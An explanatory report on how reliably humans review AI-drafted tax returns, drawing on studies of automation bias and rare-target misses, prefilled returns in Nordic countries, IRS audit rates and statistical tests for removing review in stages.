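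Tax reviewers' corrections should be right more often than these recruiters' were, because a reviewer can compare the wages on a draft return with the W-2, while nobody can reliably tell from a CV how good someone is at maths. The experiment can't show how long habits take to adjust, because it compared different people using different AI, and no recruiter saw an AI improve.

Slow adjustment could let more errors through when the AI gets worse, as it might after Congress changes the tax code. If a reviewer has settled on 12 minutes per draft when 4% of drafts have errors, and that rate goes back up to 10%, she will let 3.1% of returns through with errors.

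### When errors become rare

People tend to miss things that seldom appear. In a typical experiment on this, participants report whether they see a particular letter among similar letters, or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which targets were rare and searches in which they were present about half the time. It found no reliable change in people's ability to tell a target from everything else. But when targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, and became more inclined to answer that nothing was there by about 1.8 standard deviations.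 In tax review, this would mean noticing an odd figure and deciding that it is probably fine.

Radiologists and airport security officers were not reliably less affected than novices. The average effect may be too high because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. More than half of the qualifying comparisons also lacked the necessary data.

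Reviewers may also miss errors because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering, as the title indicates. If tax reviewers' minds wander in the same way, requiring them to spend 12 minutes on each draft would not guarantee 12 minutes of checking.

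Better AI can still reduce the share of filed returns that are wrong, even if reviewers miss a larger share of the errors. Suppose the share of drafts with errors falls from 50% to 1% and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 40%. The share of returns wrong when filed still falls from 5% to 0.4%. It would rise only if the miss rate rose by a larger factor than the draft error rate fell. For example, if the draft error rate fell from 10% to 4%, the miss rate would have to rise to more than 2.5 times its earlier level. The rare-target effect can therefore cancel much of an improvement without reversing it, but reviewers also catch fewer errors per hour.

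Most of the searches that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in only 2% to 5% of trials. Judging by the TaxLab scores, errors on difficult returns are not yet that rare. The effect is a more immediate concern for simple returns, where most drafts may already be right.

### Following wrong suggestions

Expertise protects only partly against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

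Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. They were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but still rated over half of those mammograms wrongly. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment shows how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how well any real product works.

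Another medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. So a reviewer is probably more likely to accept the AI's figure for the business use of the receptionist's camera than its figure for her wages, even though the camera figure is less certain.

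Parasuraman and Manzey's classic review of both problems, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A preparer who answers clients' calls in April while approving AI drafts is in that position. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency and bias affect experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice or training does not eliminate them.

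### Experienced users of AI agents

Data from programmers suggest that experience with AI can change how people supervise it without making them stop. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier, reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in 5% of turns. More experienced users interrupted it in around 9%. The new users had used it for about 10 sessions.

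Experienced users also approve more actions without checking them. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and this becomes more common with experience. Anthropic explains this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action in advance and instead intervene when something needs correcting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts this explanation and adds that agents check in with users more often on complex tasks. The Decoder is more skeptical, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

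The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% is evidence against the idea that familiarity simply makes people passive. It doesn't show that experienced users intervene at better moments, because the figures don't include the mistakes they missed. They may interrupt more because they set the agent harder tasks, or because they have given up the chance to reject actions before the agent takes them.

The comparison with tax is also imperfect because broken software often fails visibly, whereas a wrong filing status does not. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study of 36 people who used AI agents, participants readily identified faulty work when something visibly failed. They often missed defects that had no visible signs, and remained confident in the result.

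People also vary widely in how they check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed people who work in software, and 30.8% of survey respondents said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step. Some interviewees checked complex tasks more closely, while another often approved requests without much thought when in a hurry.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the more pessimistic argument that supervising AI wears down the abilities needed to supervise it. The Singapore Consensus reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, because users who get used to confirmation prompts start approving them without looking. Both concerns are plausible for tax reviewers, but neither source measures how fast either effect develops.

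No published study appears to examine how tax reviewers' checking changes as AI drafts improve. The closest work in accounting is about auditors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes rules for dividing work between accountants and AI, cites experiments on how much auditors rely on AI, including for complex estimates. Judging an estimate differs from noticing that a 1099 is missing, so the results may not apply to tax review.

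Firms could collect some of the missing evidence themselves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject what an agent proposes. If approval is only a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy states. A tax return approved this way would in effect be filed without human review, even though a professional signed it. A falling edit rate is hard to interpret, however, because either better drafts or worse reviewing could cause it.

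### Planted errors

A firm can resolve that ambiguity by planting errors in some drafts, counting how many its reviewers catch, and making sure none of those drafts reaches the tax authority. Airports already do something similar. Software adds images of guns or explosives to X-rays of passengers' bags and tells the screener when she has spotted one. Screeners who score too low have to take extra training.

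Planting targets can also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T or O among similar letters. In one experiment with 32 students, adding planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at letters resembling the target that the researchers had planted most often, but didn't examine more letters.

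The benefit was therefore narrow. In another experiment, with 160 participants, people who saw only one of the two letters as a planted target became no better at finding the other. A firm that plants only misread W-2s should expect its reviewers to catch more misread W-2s, but not more wrong filing statuses. To test for omitted income, it would have to plant a client interview in which the agent never asked about cash income.

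Planting errors is also expensive if the aim is to keep reviewers alert. The students saw one planted target for every three real trials. At that rate, a firm with 1,000 drafts would have to review 333 fake ones, which would cost about $4,000 at 12 minutes and $12 each. If the catch rate rose by the same 7.6 percentage points, the firm would catch three more of its 40 real errors and save about $2,400. A few dozen planted errors would be much cheaper and still give a rough measure of the catch rate.

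Other studies are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people examine every scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including pairing up searchers and slowing them down. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also led people to report more targets that weren't there. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase. In a tax firm, false alarms would waste time and could introduce errors into correct drafts.

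### Feedback and independent judgement

Telling reviewers whether each decision was right may do harm when errors are rare. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, studies that gave feedback after every trial found a larger shift towards answering that nothing was there, probably because the feedback mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find. A reviewer who hears 96 times in 100 that a draft was fine learns to expect the same of the next one.

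Caruso and colleagues cite a breast-screening experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report a problem. A firm shouldn't deceive its staff, but it could show reviewers the real errors they missed without confirming every correct approval. Nobody seems to have tested this on tax reviewers.

Researchers call a step that makes someone think before accepting advice a cognitive forcing function. One example is asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment that combined such steps with incorrect AI suggestions about nutrition, though nutrition choices are much simpler than a tax return. The title of a well-known paper on the method says only that it "can reduce overreliance on AI".

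A tax reviewer could decide a few important items, such as the filing status, from the interview notes before she sees the AI's answers. This would target automation bias directly, because she would have to notice when her answer differed from the AI's. It wouldn't help with facts missing from the notes, and she couldn't do it for the whole return without preparing the return again.

Reviewers could also prepare an occasional return by hand. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates how people monitor automated systems, earlier experiments established that handing control back to people from time to time helps prevent complacency. Preparing returns by hand would also help tax staff keep the skills they need to recognise errors.

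Explanations from the AI are a less reliable remedy. A presentation hosted by NASA argues that more automation causes bigger problems when it fails, and that making the system more transparent can reduce them. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Several interviewees in *Let the Agent Do It?* skipped the agent's reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much to read. A tax product that displays its agents' reasoning may have the same problem, especially if the reviewer has many drafts to approve.

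### Workload, time and fees

Parasuraman and Manzey's findings support giving reviewers uninterrupted time, but don't give a maximum number of returns per day. Making people slow down has had mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forced delay did not eliminate the rare-target effect, while Caruso and colleagues cite one in which a delay reduced it. Their meta-analysis found no reliable difference between searches with and without time limits, although the tasks with short limits may have been easier.

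Time pressure can reduce checking even if the reviewer's attention is perfect. If the April backlog doubles the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time to $2, the most cost-effective review of a draft with a 4% chance of error falls from about 12 minutes to 5. The chance that an error remains after review then doubles to 2.5%. Adding staff in April would help, but training reviewers to be vigilant would not.

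Rewards for finding errors may help people keep checking. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards reduced the tendency to miss rare targets. But Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn up to $20 for accuracy, on top of an average hourly rate of about $40. Those with the better AI still spent over a third less time per application than those with the worse one. He had no group without a bonus, so the study can't show whether they would have spent even less time without it.

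There seems to be no direct evidence on how fee pressure affects the review of AI drafts, but the effort model suggests that firms will review less when they bear less of the loss from errors. Suppose a firm charges a flat fee, 4% of drafts are wrong, and the firm bears $373 of each $800 error while its client and the Treasury bear the rest. The firm's cheapest option is then to spend 4 minutes reviewing each draft, as the reviewer who looked complacent in the first table did. If the firm bears $250 or less, its cheapest option is not to review at all. Planted errors would reveal the low catch rate, but the firm would have little reason to raise it unless a guarantee, a penalty or the threat of losing clients made it bear more of the loss.

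## Prefilled returns, where filing with little or no checking is already practised

Norway's tax authority fills in tax returns and sends them to taxpayers to check by 30 April. If a return needs no changes, the taxpayer does not have to submit it, and the authority treats silence as acceptance, according to PwC's *Tax administration* (2026). Some of these returns probably take effect without anyone having read them, so they are the closest existing practice to AI filing without human review. Their value as evidence about AI depends on how often they are wrong and how closely an AI draft resembles them.

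### How a return gets filled in and accepted

Employers, banks and other organisations report what they paid or received during the year. The tax authority enters these amounts on each person's return and computes the tax by fixed rules. The taxpayer receives the draft and can correct it, confirm it or ignore it.

Countries differ in what happens if a taxpayer ignores a prefilled return. Some require active confirmation, so the return isn't filed until the taxpayer approves it, while others use silent acceptance, so the draft takes effect once the deadline passes.

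Neither system shows whether the taxpayer checked the return. She could approve it without reading it, or check it carefully, find nothing wrong and not respond.

If the United States prefilled returns, the receptionist's draft could include her hotel wages and the wedding agency's payments, because the IRS receives forms reporting both. It could also carry over her filing status and her son from last year's return. It would omit the cash from the two weddings and the cost of the camera, because nobody reports them to the IRS.

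Prefilling is common but often partial. According to the OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), 87.7% of the tax administrations it covers prefilled personal income tax returns in 2023, up from 78.9% in 2018. Of those, 88% filled in wages, 58% interest, 40% capital gains and 26% childcare expenses. In a growing number of countries the tax authority completes the whole return, and some of these countries treat it as agreed if the taxpayer doesn't respond.

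### Norway since the early 1990s

Norway has prefilled tax returns for employees and pensioners since the early 1990s, according to the Norwegian accounting journal Revisjon og Regnskap (2024). Taxpayers still had to submit the returns. By 2003 the tax authority was building an online service for submitting them, which it planned to finish by 2005 (Norwegian Tax Administration, 2003).

In 2008 Norway exempted employees and pensioners from submitting a return if they had no changes to make. More people used the exemption than the Norwegian Tax Administration had expected. According to its *Annual Report 2008* (2008), the number of returns that employees and pensioners submitted online fell from 2.2 million to 1.1 million in one year.

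*Lønnstakere og pensjonisters bruk og oppfatning av leveringsfritaket 2008* (Kavli, 2008) reports a survey of 1,000 employees and pensioners, conducted for the authority that June. Of the respondents, 48% had used the exemption. About 60% of the users cited convenience, 35% said they had no changes, and 3% said they had forgotten to submit. The users had spent an average of 34 minutes checking their returns, compared with 32 minutes for people who submitted theirs unchanged, so using the exemption was not a sign of carelessness in this group. But the survey included only people who had checked their returns, so it can't show how many Norwegians never looked at theirs.

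Comparing a later survey with official records gives a rough idea. Statistics Norway (2013) reports that silence approved 64.4% of personal returns in 2010, rising to 67.1% in 2012. In a 2010 survey, Synovate (2010) found that only 46% of people said they had used the exemption. Suppose that survey also interviewed only people who had checked, and that everyone who never looked stayed silent. If *u* is the share who never looked, then

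*u* + (1 − *u*) × 46% = 64.4%

which gives *u* ≈ 34%. On these assumptions, about a third of returns took effect unread.

The gap could also come from people misremembering what they did. Another 17% of the people in the 2010 survey said they had submitted a return although they could have used the exemption. If all of them had actually only looked at the return, the survey total would be 63%, close to the official figure, and almost every return could have been read. In a survey for the bank DNB, reported by Berglund, 97% of Norwegians over 60 and 81% of those aged 18 to 29 said they checked their returns carefully. The share of returns that went unread in 2010 could be anywhere from almost none to about a third.

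Since then, actively submitting a return seems to have become more common. About 4.5 million people had a tax settlement in 2012, so if two-thirds of them submitted nothing, about 1.5 million submitted a return. By the end of April 2026, 4.3 million people had checked their returns and more than 3 million had submitted them (The Local, *Final reminder for tax returns in Norway*, 2026). Submitting has become easy, since most people with nothing to add can click to approve the authority's figures (newsinenglish.no, 2017).

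Norway's tax rules and data make this system possible. Before adopting prefilled returns, the country simplified how people compute their income and reduced the number of deductions and allowances (Tax Policy Center's *What are prepopulated tax returns*, 2024). Its tax authority now collects over 60 million pieces of information from more than 60,000 organisations, including trade unions and nurseries. Taxpayers must still correct errors, add missing information, such as a loan from a foreign bank, and claim some deductions themselves (Norwegian Tax Administration's *The tax return*).

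### What Finns stopped reporting

Norway introduced silent acceptance for everyone eligible at once, which makes its effect hard to isolate. The effect of prefilled returns is easier to isolate in Finland, which introduced them gradually from 1995. Municipalities used different rules to select the taxpayers who received them, so two people with similar ages, incomes and past deductions could get different forms because they lived in different places.

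Kotakorpi and Laamanen (2016), in *Prefilled income tax returns and tax compliance*, used this as a natural experiment. Using tax records on about a million people, they matched each person who first received a prefilled return between 1995 and 1997 with a similar person elsewhere who had to complete a full return. The tax authority had the same third-party reports on both groups, so any difference in what the two groups reported should come from the form. Prefilled returns arrived in late May, and recipients had until mid-June to correct them. If they did nothing, the authority's figures took effect.

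| Item | On the prefilled form? | Share reporting it before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage interest deduction (1997) | Yes | 21.5% | +5.1 percentage points |
| Other deductions, such as travel to work | No | About 44% | −12.6 points |
| Capital income and other self-reported income | No | 9.4% | −1.3 points |
| Taxable wealth | No | About 52% | −3.4 points |

People claimed more of what the authority had filled in and reported less of everything it had left blank. More than a quarter of those who would otherwise have claimed the other deductions did not. There was no reliable change in reported wages, which the authority already knew about and had taxed in advance.

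Most of the missing claims were small. Deductions above 7,000 markka, the Finnish currency of the time, showed no reliable drop. The researchers concluded that people mainly skipped items that weren't worth the effort of learning the rules and amending the return. Some may also have forgotten the items. Cheating is a weaker explanation, because cheats would hide income but keep claiming deductions, and these taxpayers reported less of both.

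Kotakorpi and Laamanen found no effect on the total tax people paid, and they count this in favour of prefilling. But their estimate is too imprecise to rule out that Finns overpaid slightly. They estimated an increase of 43 markka per person, with a 95% margin of error of about 334 markka either way. Average deductions on the blank lines fell by 469 markka, or about €138 at 2013 wage levels. At an assumed tax rate of 30%, that would cost a taxpayer about 141 markka, well within the margin of error.

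The programme also grew more slowly once it had covered the easier cases. The share of taxpayers who were sent prefilled returns rose from 7.4% in 1995 to 67.7% in 1999, but only to 68.4% by 2004.

### Errors for and against the taxpayer

The Finnish study shows what people do about blank lines. Experiments have tested what they do about wrong figures.

In the Dutch experiment by van Dijk and colleagues, compliance was highest with correctly prefilled returns, followed by blank returns, returns with a figure that was too high, and returns with a figure that was too low, according to the study's abstract. Participants therefore complied more with no figure than with a wrong one, even when the error cost them money.

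Fonseca and Grimshaw (2015) ran a similar experiment with UK taxpayers. Correct prefilled figures had no effect on compliance, so the experiment did not reproduce the benefit found in the Dutch one. Wrong income figures reduced compliance, and some participants overpaid when the figure was above their true income. Messages about other people's behaviour helped only if they responded to what the participant was doing while filing.

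Both experiments suggest that taxpayers correct errors against them more readily than errors in their favour, though not always. The experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in real life, where the amounts are larger and an audit is possible.

Denmark's tax authority also has to decide which corrections to accept. When taxpayers change their annual assessments online, automatic checks reject changes that are inconsistent, very improbable or contradicted by other data. The taxpayer must then enter something else or contact the authority. According to the OECD, these checks stop more than a million attempts a year by over 500,000 people. The rejected entries differ from those people's latest assessments by a total of nearly DKK 1.1 billion, or at most about DKK 2,200 (€300) per person if both figures cover the same year.

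Few people contact the authority after a rejection, which the OECD interprets as a sign that the checks cause little trouble. Some people may also have given up on a deduction they were entitled to. The Danish total does not separate invalid claims from valid ones that people abandoned. Fonseca and Grimshaw found that making prefilled figures harder to edit may worsen compliance when the figures are wrong.

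Prefilling can also give people deductions they would have missed. Kotakorpi and Laamanen cite a Danish study by Gillitzer and Skov, in which more people received the deduction for charitable gifts after the tax authority began collecting reports of donations and prefilling them on returns. The reporting and the prefilling began at the same time for the whole population, so the study can't separate their effects.

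### How many US returns the IRS could prefill

The best estimate of accuracy comes from the United States, which doesn't prefill returns. *Automatic Tax Filing* (Goodman, Lim and colleagues, 2022) simulated prefilled returns for tax year 2019 using a sample of 344,400 real returns, weighted to represent all 152 million. The simulation used only third-party reports for 2019 and the previous year's return, which supplied filing status and dependents.

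The paper measures accuracy in two ways. The first calculates the tax from the prefilled data and counts the return as accurate if the result is within $100 of what the taxpayer reported. By this measure, 41% of returns were accurate. The second checks for 22 situations that would make a prefilled return wrong, such as a new baby or a deduction that nobody reports to the IRS, and 48% of returns had none of them.

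Accuracy varied widely by line of the return. The simulation got wages right for 90% of people who had them, pensions for 81%, and capital gains for 44%. It got the category that includes self-employment income right only 23% of the time. Between 60% and 80% of returns were accurate in the lowest tenth by income, and between 10% and 30% in the highest.

Even very simple returns were often wrong. Returns were accurate for 78% to 82% of single people with no dependents, wages below $100,000, no other income and no deductions or credits unknown to the IRS. Most errors were mismatches between the wages on the W-2 and those on the return. An error rate of around 20% is more than twice the 8.4% threshold in the earlier example of a quick check on a wage return, so under the costs assumed there, a taxpayer would still be better off checking.

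The IRS could not select this group in advance, because it would not know whose circumstances had changed. If it chose people whose returns had been equally simple the year before, accuracy would fall to between 69% and 77%. Asking everyone about their filing status and dependents first would make about 7.6 million more returns accurate across the whole population.

For these figures, the simulation treated the taxpayer's filed return as correct, although many filed returns are wrong. If a taxpayer misreported her wages and the W-2 was right, the simulation counted the prefilled return as wrong. When the researchers ignored mismatches on wages, interest, dividends and pensions, the 48% figure rose to 56%. Some of those mismatches were real errors by employers or banks, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

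The prefilled tax was too high on about 62 million returns, by an average of $4,200, and too low on 28 million, by an average of $8,800. The median errors were much smaller, at $1,400 and $1,300 respectively. If everyone had accepted these drafts unchanged, overpayments would have totalled about $261 billion and underpayments about $247 billion. Total revenue would hardly have changed, even though many people would have paid the wrong amount. Stable revenue, as in Finland, is therefore weak evidence that individual returns are right.

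If people corrected only the errors that cost them money, income tax revenue would fall by 18%, according to Goodman and colleagues. They present this as an extreme case and expect most people with a wrong prefilled return to correct it, because the errors are so large. That seems less likely for someone who would owe another $8,800 by correcting it.

### Whether the comparison with AI holds

A supporter of filing without human review could argue that many people already let a prefilled return take effect with little or no checking and their tax systems work, so AI drafts should be treated the same way. This assumes that unchecked prefilled returns are accurate and that AI drafts are similar to them in the ways that matter.

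The Norwegian evidence doesn't establish how accurate unchecked returns are, because the official figures count how many people stayed silent, and people can silently accept a wrong return as easily as a correct one. Norwegian returns are probably much more accurate than those in the American simulation, because Norway simplified its rules and collects more data. An AI company can't simplify the tax code or require nurseries to report their fees, so in the United States it would have to work with American rules and whatever records its customers keep.

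The two kinds of return also rely on different sources. For wages and bank interest, an AI system could use the same third-party reports as the authority, so the comparison is quite close. The main remaining risk would be misreading a document, which importing the data directly would avoid. For the receptionist's camera, the system needs her own records and a judgement about business use, and experience with prefilled wages is little help in predicting how well it would do.

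AI also has an advantage here because it can ask about the wedding cash, which a prefilled return based only on reported data can't include. The simulated IRS drafts were wrong for more than half of taxpayers, while the best final-result accuracy in TaxLab was 81.8%. The two tests used different taxpayers and different definitions of a correct return, so they don't prove that AI is better, but they show why asking questions could help when reported data is incomplete.

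Prefilling looks safer when only selected taxpayers receive it than it would if everyone did. Finland's most restrictive starting group included only pensioners and young people with low earnings, and later rules sometimes used about 70 facts from previous years to decide who qualified. A good record with those taxpayers would support filing without human review for similar ones, but not for a photographer with mixed expenses.

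A prefilled return is based on third-party data the authority already holds, so comparing the two will not reveal a mistake in that data. If a bank reports the wrong interest, the draft will match the authority's records. An AI draft prepared from the taxpayer's own documents can be more independent, so the authority can compare its wages and interest with what employers and banks reported and find some errors that nobody caught before filing. It can't do this for the camera or the cash, where an AI draft is most likely to need judgement or facts from the taxpayer.

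Errors are easier to correct in prefilled returns than in AI-filed ones, because the tax authority holds every return and applies the same fixed rules to all of them. If it finds a mistake in a rule, it can recalculate the affected returns itself. An AI vendor could do this only if it had kept the necessary records, and it would still have to send the corrections to the authority.

An AI draft may also tempt taxpayers to cheat less than a prefilled return does. *Could the United States adopt a prepopulated tax return system?* (Tax Policy Center, 2024) warns that a prefilled return shows the taxpayer what the authority knows, and she may decide to report nothing else. An AI draft built from her own records doesn't show her this, unless the product imports her IRS data and labels it as such.

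Taxpayers would probably leave blank lines blank in an AI-prepared draft too, because their time and knowledge are limited whoever prepares it. They would probably also have less incentive to correct errors in their favour than other errors. An AI product whose customers have stopped reading their drafts should therefore ask them directly about income and deductions missing from the return.

Norway's tax authority receives information from other countries about the finances of more than 350,000 people in Norway. According to Melo's *Nesten halvparten vet ikke at inntekt og formue i utlandet skal føres* ("Nearly half don't know that foreign income and wealth must be reported"), the authority notifies some of these taxpayers that it has information about their foreign assets but leaves the amounts for them to fill in. An AI agent could do the same with the receptionist's camera by showing her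 the purchase and asking how much she used it for weddings, without suggesting a percentage. The Dutch and UK experiments suggest that she would be more likely to report the right amount if the field were blank than if it contained a wrong guess.

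## What evidence would justify removing review, and when it should return

Finland first sent prefilled returns to people with simple finances and added others over several years. An AI vendor could similarly drop human review one class of return at a time. For each class, it would need evidence that its drafts are rarely wrong and a way to notice if errors became more common.

### How many returns a test needs

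Suppose a tester checks *n* drafts from a system with a draft error rate of *p*. If errors are independent, the chance that she finds none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Once that chance is down to 5%, a flawless result lets her say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*. The number of returns she needs is therefore

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 returns without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. TaxLab has 55 cases. Getting all of them right would show only that the error rate is below about 5.3%, and the best model tested got 64% of them completely right.

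A test can continue after an error, but it then needs more returns. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 returns if none are wrong, 473 if one is, and 628 if two are. Vendors should plan for a longer test, because a system that gets 1 return in 200 wrong, well within the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting 299 right in a row.

A bad system can also pass by luck if its vendor keeps testing new versions. If ten versions each get 1% of returns wrong and the vendor tests each on 299 new returns, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The vendor should therefore set the size of the test in advance and publish the result of every attempt.

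The formula is also valid only if the test cases resemble the returns people will file. Columbia DAPLab chose TaxLab's cases to cover many tax issues, so they are probably harder than ordinary returns. A vendor could end up with easier cases by testing only returns from customers who finished without contacting support. Randomly sampling returns from everyone in the class avoids both problems, but the result applies only to that class.

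Similar cases can also pass or fail together, which makes a test less informative than its size suggests. TaxLab's 55 cases are based on ten taxpayers designed by an accountant. If all the cases based on the same taxpayer always passed or failed together, a perfect score would count as only ten independent results, and the upper limit on the error rate would be 26%. That assumption is extreme, since most pairs of cases share few tax issues, but the real limit is probably somewhat above the 5.3% for 55 independent cases.

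The number of returns needed also depends on what share of errors the markers miss. If they miss one in five, the tester needs 373 returns with no detected errors, rather than 299, to show that the true error rate is below 1%.

Even a sound test can miss a rare mistake that affects many people. If a system misreads a rule that applies to one return in 1,000, a sample of 299 returns has a 74% chance of including no affected return.

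### Why filed returns give little feedback

The IRS questions too few returns for a vendor to learn its error rate by the cheaper method of filing the drafts and waiting to see how many are questioned. The IRS says it processed almost 162.8 million individual returns in fiscal year 2025, and the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* reports that it closed 441,578 audits of individual returns. That is about one audit for every 370 returns, although many of those audits concerned returns from earlier years.

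Coverage by tax year is a fairer measure. Big Ideas for Small Business, citing the same Data Book, reports that by September 2025 the IRS had examined 0.36% of individual returns for tax years 2015 to 2023. Two years earlier, the figure for tax years 2013 to 2021 was 0.44%, according to the IRS (2024). At 0.36%, a vendor would have to file about 83,000 returns for the IRS to audit 299 of them.

Those 299 would not be a random sample, because the IRS picks many returns for audit by computerised screening. It also audits the richest taxpayers far more often. For tax year 2021, the IRS's *Compliance presence* puts the audit rate at 6.6% for people with incomes of $10 million or more.

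The IRS also started 30% fewer individual audits in fiscal year 2025 than in 2024, partly because of staff cuts, according to TIGTA findings reported in Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. In 2025, it opened about 43,000 audits of people with incomes above $400,000 and about 264,000 of everyone else (Taxgirl, 2026). TIGTA expects the effects of the staff cuts to become clearer over time.

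Audit results arrive slowly. Some audits close within a year, but others take several. The IRS generally has three years from a return's due date to assess more tax, or six if the return understated income by 25% or more. In the 2025 Data Book, the latest tax year outside the normal three-year limit is 2021. People filed most returns for that year in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

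Early results can also make a system look better than it is. The IRS notes that audits resulting in no change tend to close faster than those that result in changes. A vendor that looked at its customers' completed audits after a year would therefore overestimate the share that end with no change.

Automated matching reaches more people. The IRS compares returns with the W-2s, 1099s and similar forms it receives from employers, banks and other payers. If the figures differ, an examiner looks at the return and may send a CP2000 notice proposing a change, as the IRS's *Topic no. 652, Notice of underreported income* explains. The IRS closed 987,460 cases under this programme in fiscal year 2025, equal to about 0.6% of the individual returns it processed that year.

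The IRS says this matching takes several months. The tax professionals' magazine EA Journal (2017) described a longer schedule, in which the database of third-party forms for 2015 filled up during 2016 and matching began in early 2017. On that schedule, a customer who filed in April 2016 would have heard nothing for at least nine months. By then the next filing season would have begun, and the vendor could already be repeating the mistake. The notice includes interest from the original due date.

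Matching returns against third-party data can't reveal income that nobody reported, such as the receptionist's cash, and it is poor at finding overpayments. A CP2000 notice can propose a refund only if that data points to one, and the data wouldn't show that a draft had left out the deduction for her camera.

Suppose a vendor files 10,000 returns and 500 are wrong. If the IRS audited 0.36% at random, it would examine about two of the wrong ones. A year with few audit findings is therefore almost no evidence that the software is accurate. To learn the software's error rate, the vendor would have to pay people to prepare a random sample of the returns again.

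### When the law or the model changes

Even a large test goes out of date when tax law changes. In July 2025 Congress passed what the administration calls the Working Families Tax Cuts Act, which applied to income people had been earning since January. It added deductions for overtime, car loan interest and older people, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Provides Year in Review in 2025 Data Book*.

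A vendor could have prepared 2,995 returns for tax year 2024 without an error and still never have handled the overtime deduction, which first applied in 2025. The deduction affects even the simplest class of return, since a hotel worker with a single W-2 may have been paid for overtime. If a fifth of the class claims the deduction and the system gets a tenth of those claims wrong, its error rate rises by about 2 percentage points. That would put a system that was safely below a 1% limit in 2024 well above it in 2025.

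Some of the old evidence remains useful after the law changes. TaxLab records which rules produced each figure, so a tester could find the cases that depend on a changed rule and concentrate on those. HMRC plans to explore requiring developers to test their products against current legislation before release.

Replacing the language model is harder to contain, because the new model could differ on any return. One way to limit the work is to give both versions the same old files and have a professional check only the drafts that differ. Where the two drafts agree, the new one is wrong only if the old one was. So on those files

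new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of drafts where the new version differs and is wrong

Suppose the versions disagree on 60 of 3,000 files and the new one is wrong in 9 of those. Its error rate on the files is then at most 0.3 percentage points above the old one's, and the professional has checked 60 returns instead of 3,000. This comparison works well for reading documents but less well for interviews, because the new model may ask a question that the old one never asked, and the file will not contain the customer's answer.

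### An illustration of staged removal

Several people and authorities have recommended or used gradual steps. Danny Werfel, the former IRS commissioner, advises firms to give AI more work only after testing their human checks. HMRC plans to test its emerging standards with a smaller group of software providers before finalising them. Nobody appears to have published a full sequence for removing review from AI-drafted tax returns, so the one below is illustrative.

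The class covers a single person with one W-2, some bank interest, no dependents and only the standard deduction. Before drafting the return, the software asks about cash, side work and any other income that produced no form. Anyone who reports such income leaves the class and gets a full review.

The sequence uses an error limit of 1%. In the earlier example of a quick check on a wage return, the review threshold was 8.4%, and 35 flawless returns would be enough to show that a system's error rate was below it. The stricter limit accounts for costs that example ignored, such as those from one mistake repeated on thousands of returns.

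| Stage | Test for entering it | Evidence collected | Trigger for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel preparation: a person prepares and files every return without seeing the AI draft | The system passes a test with an answer key for the current tax year | Every difference between the two returns, and which one was right | A second wrong draft restarts the count once the vendor has fixed the cause |
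| Full review: a person checks every AI draft before filing | At most 1 wrong AI draft in 473 | Corrections, and the catch rate on planted errors | An eighth correction within 2,000 returns, or a catch rate below 70% |
| Sampled review: a person re-prepares a random quarter of the returns before filing | At most 7 corrections in 2,000 returns, with a catch rate of at least 70% | Errors in the random sample | A third error among the last 628 returns checked |
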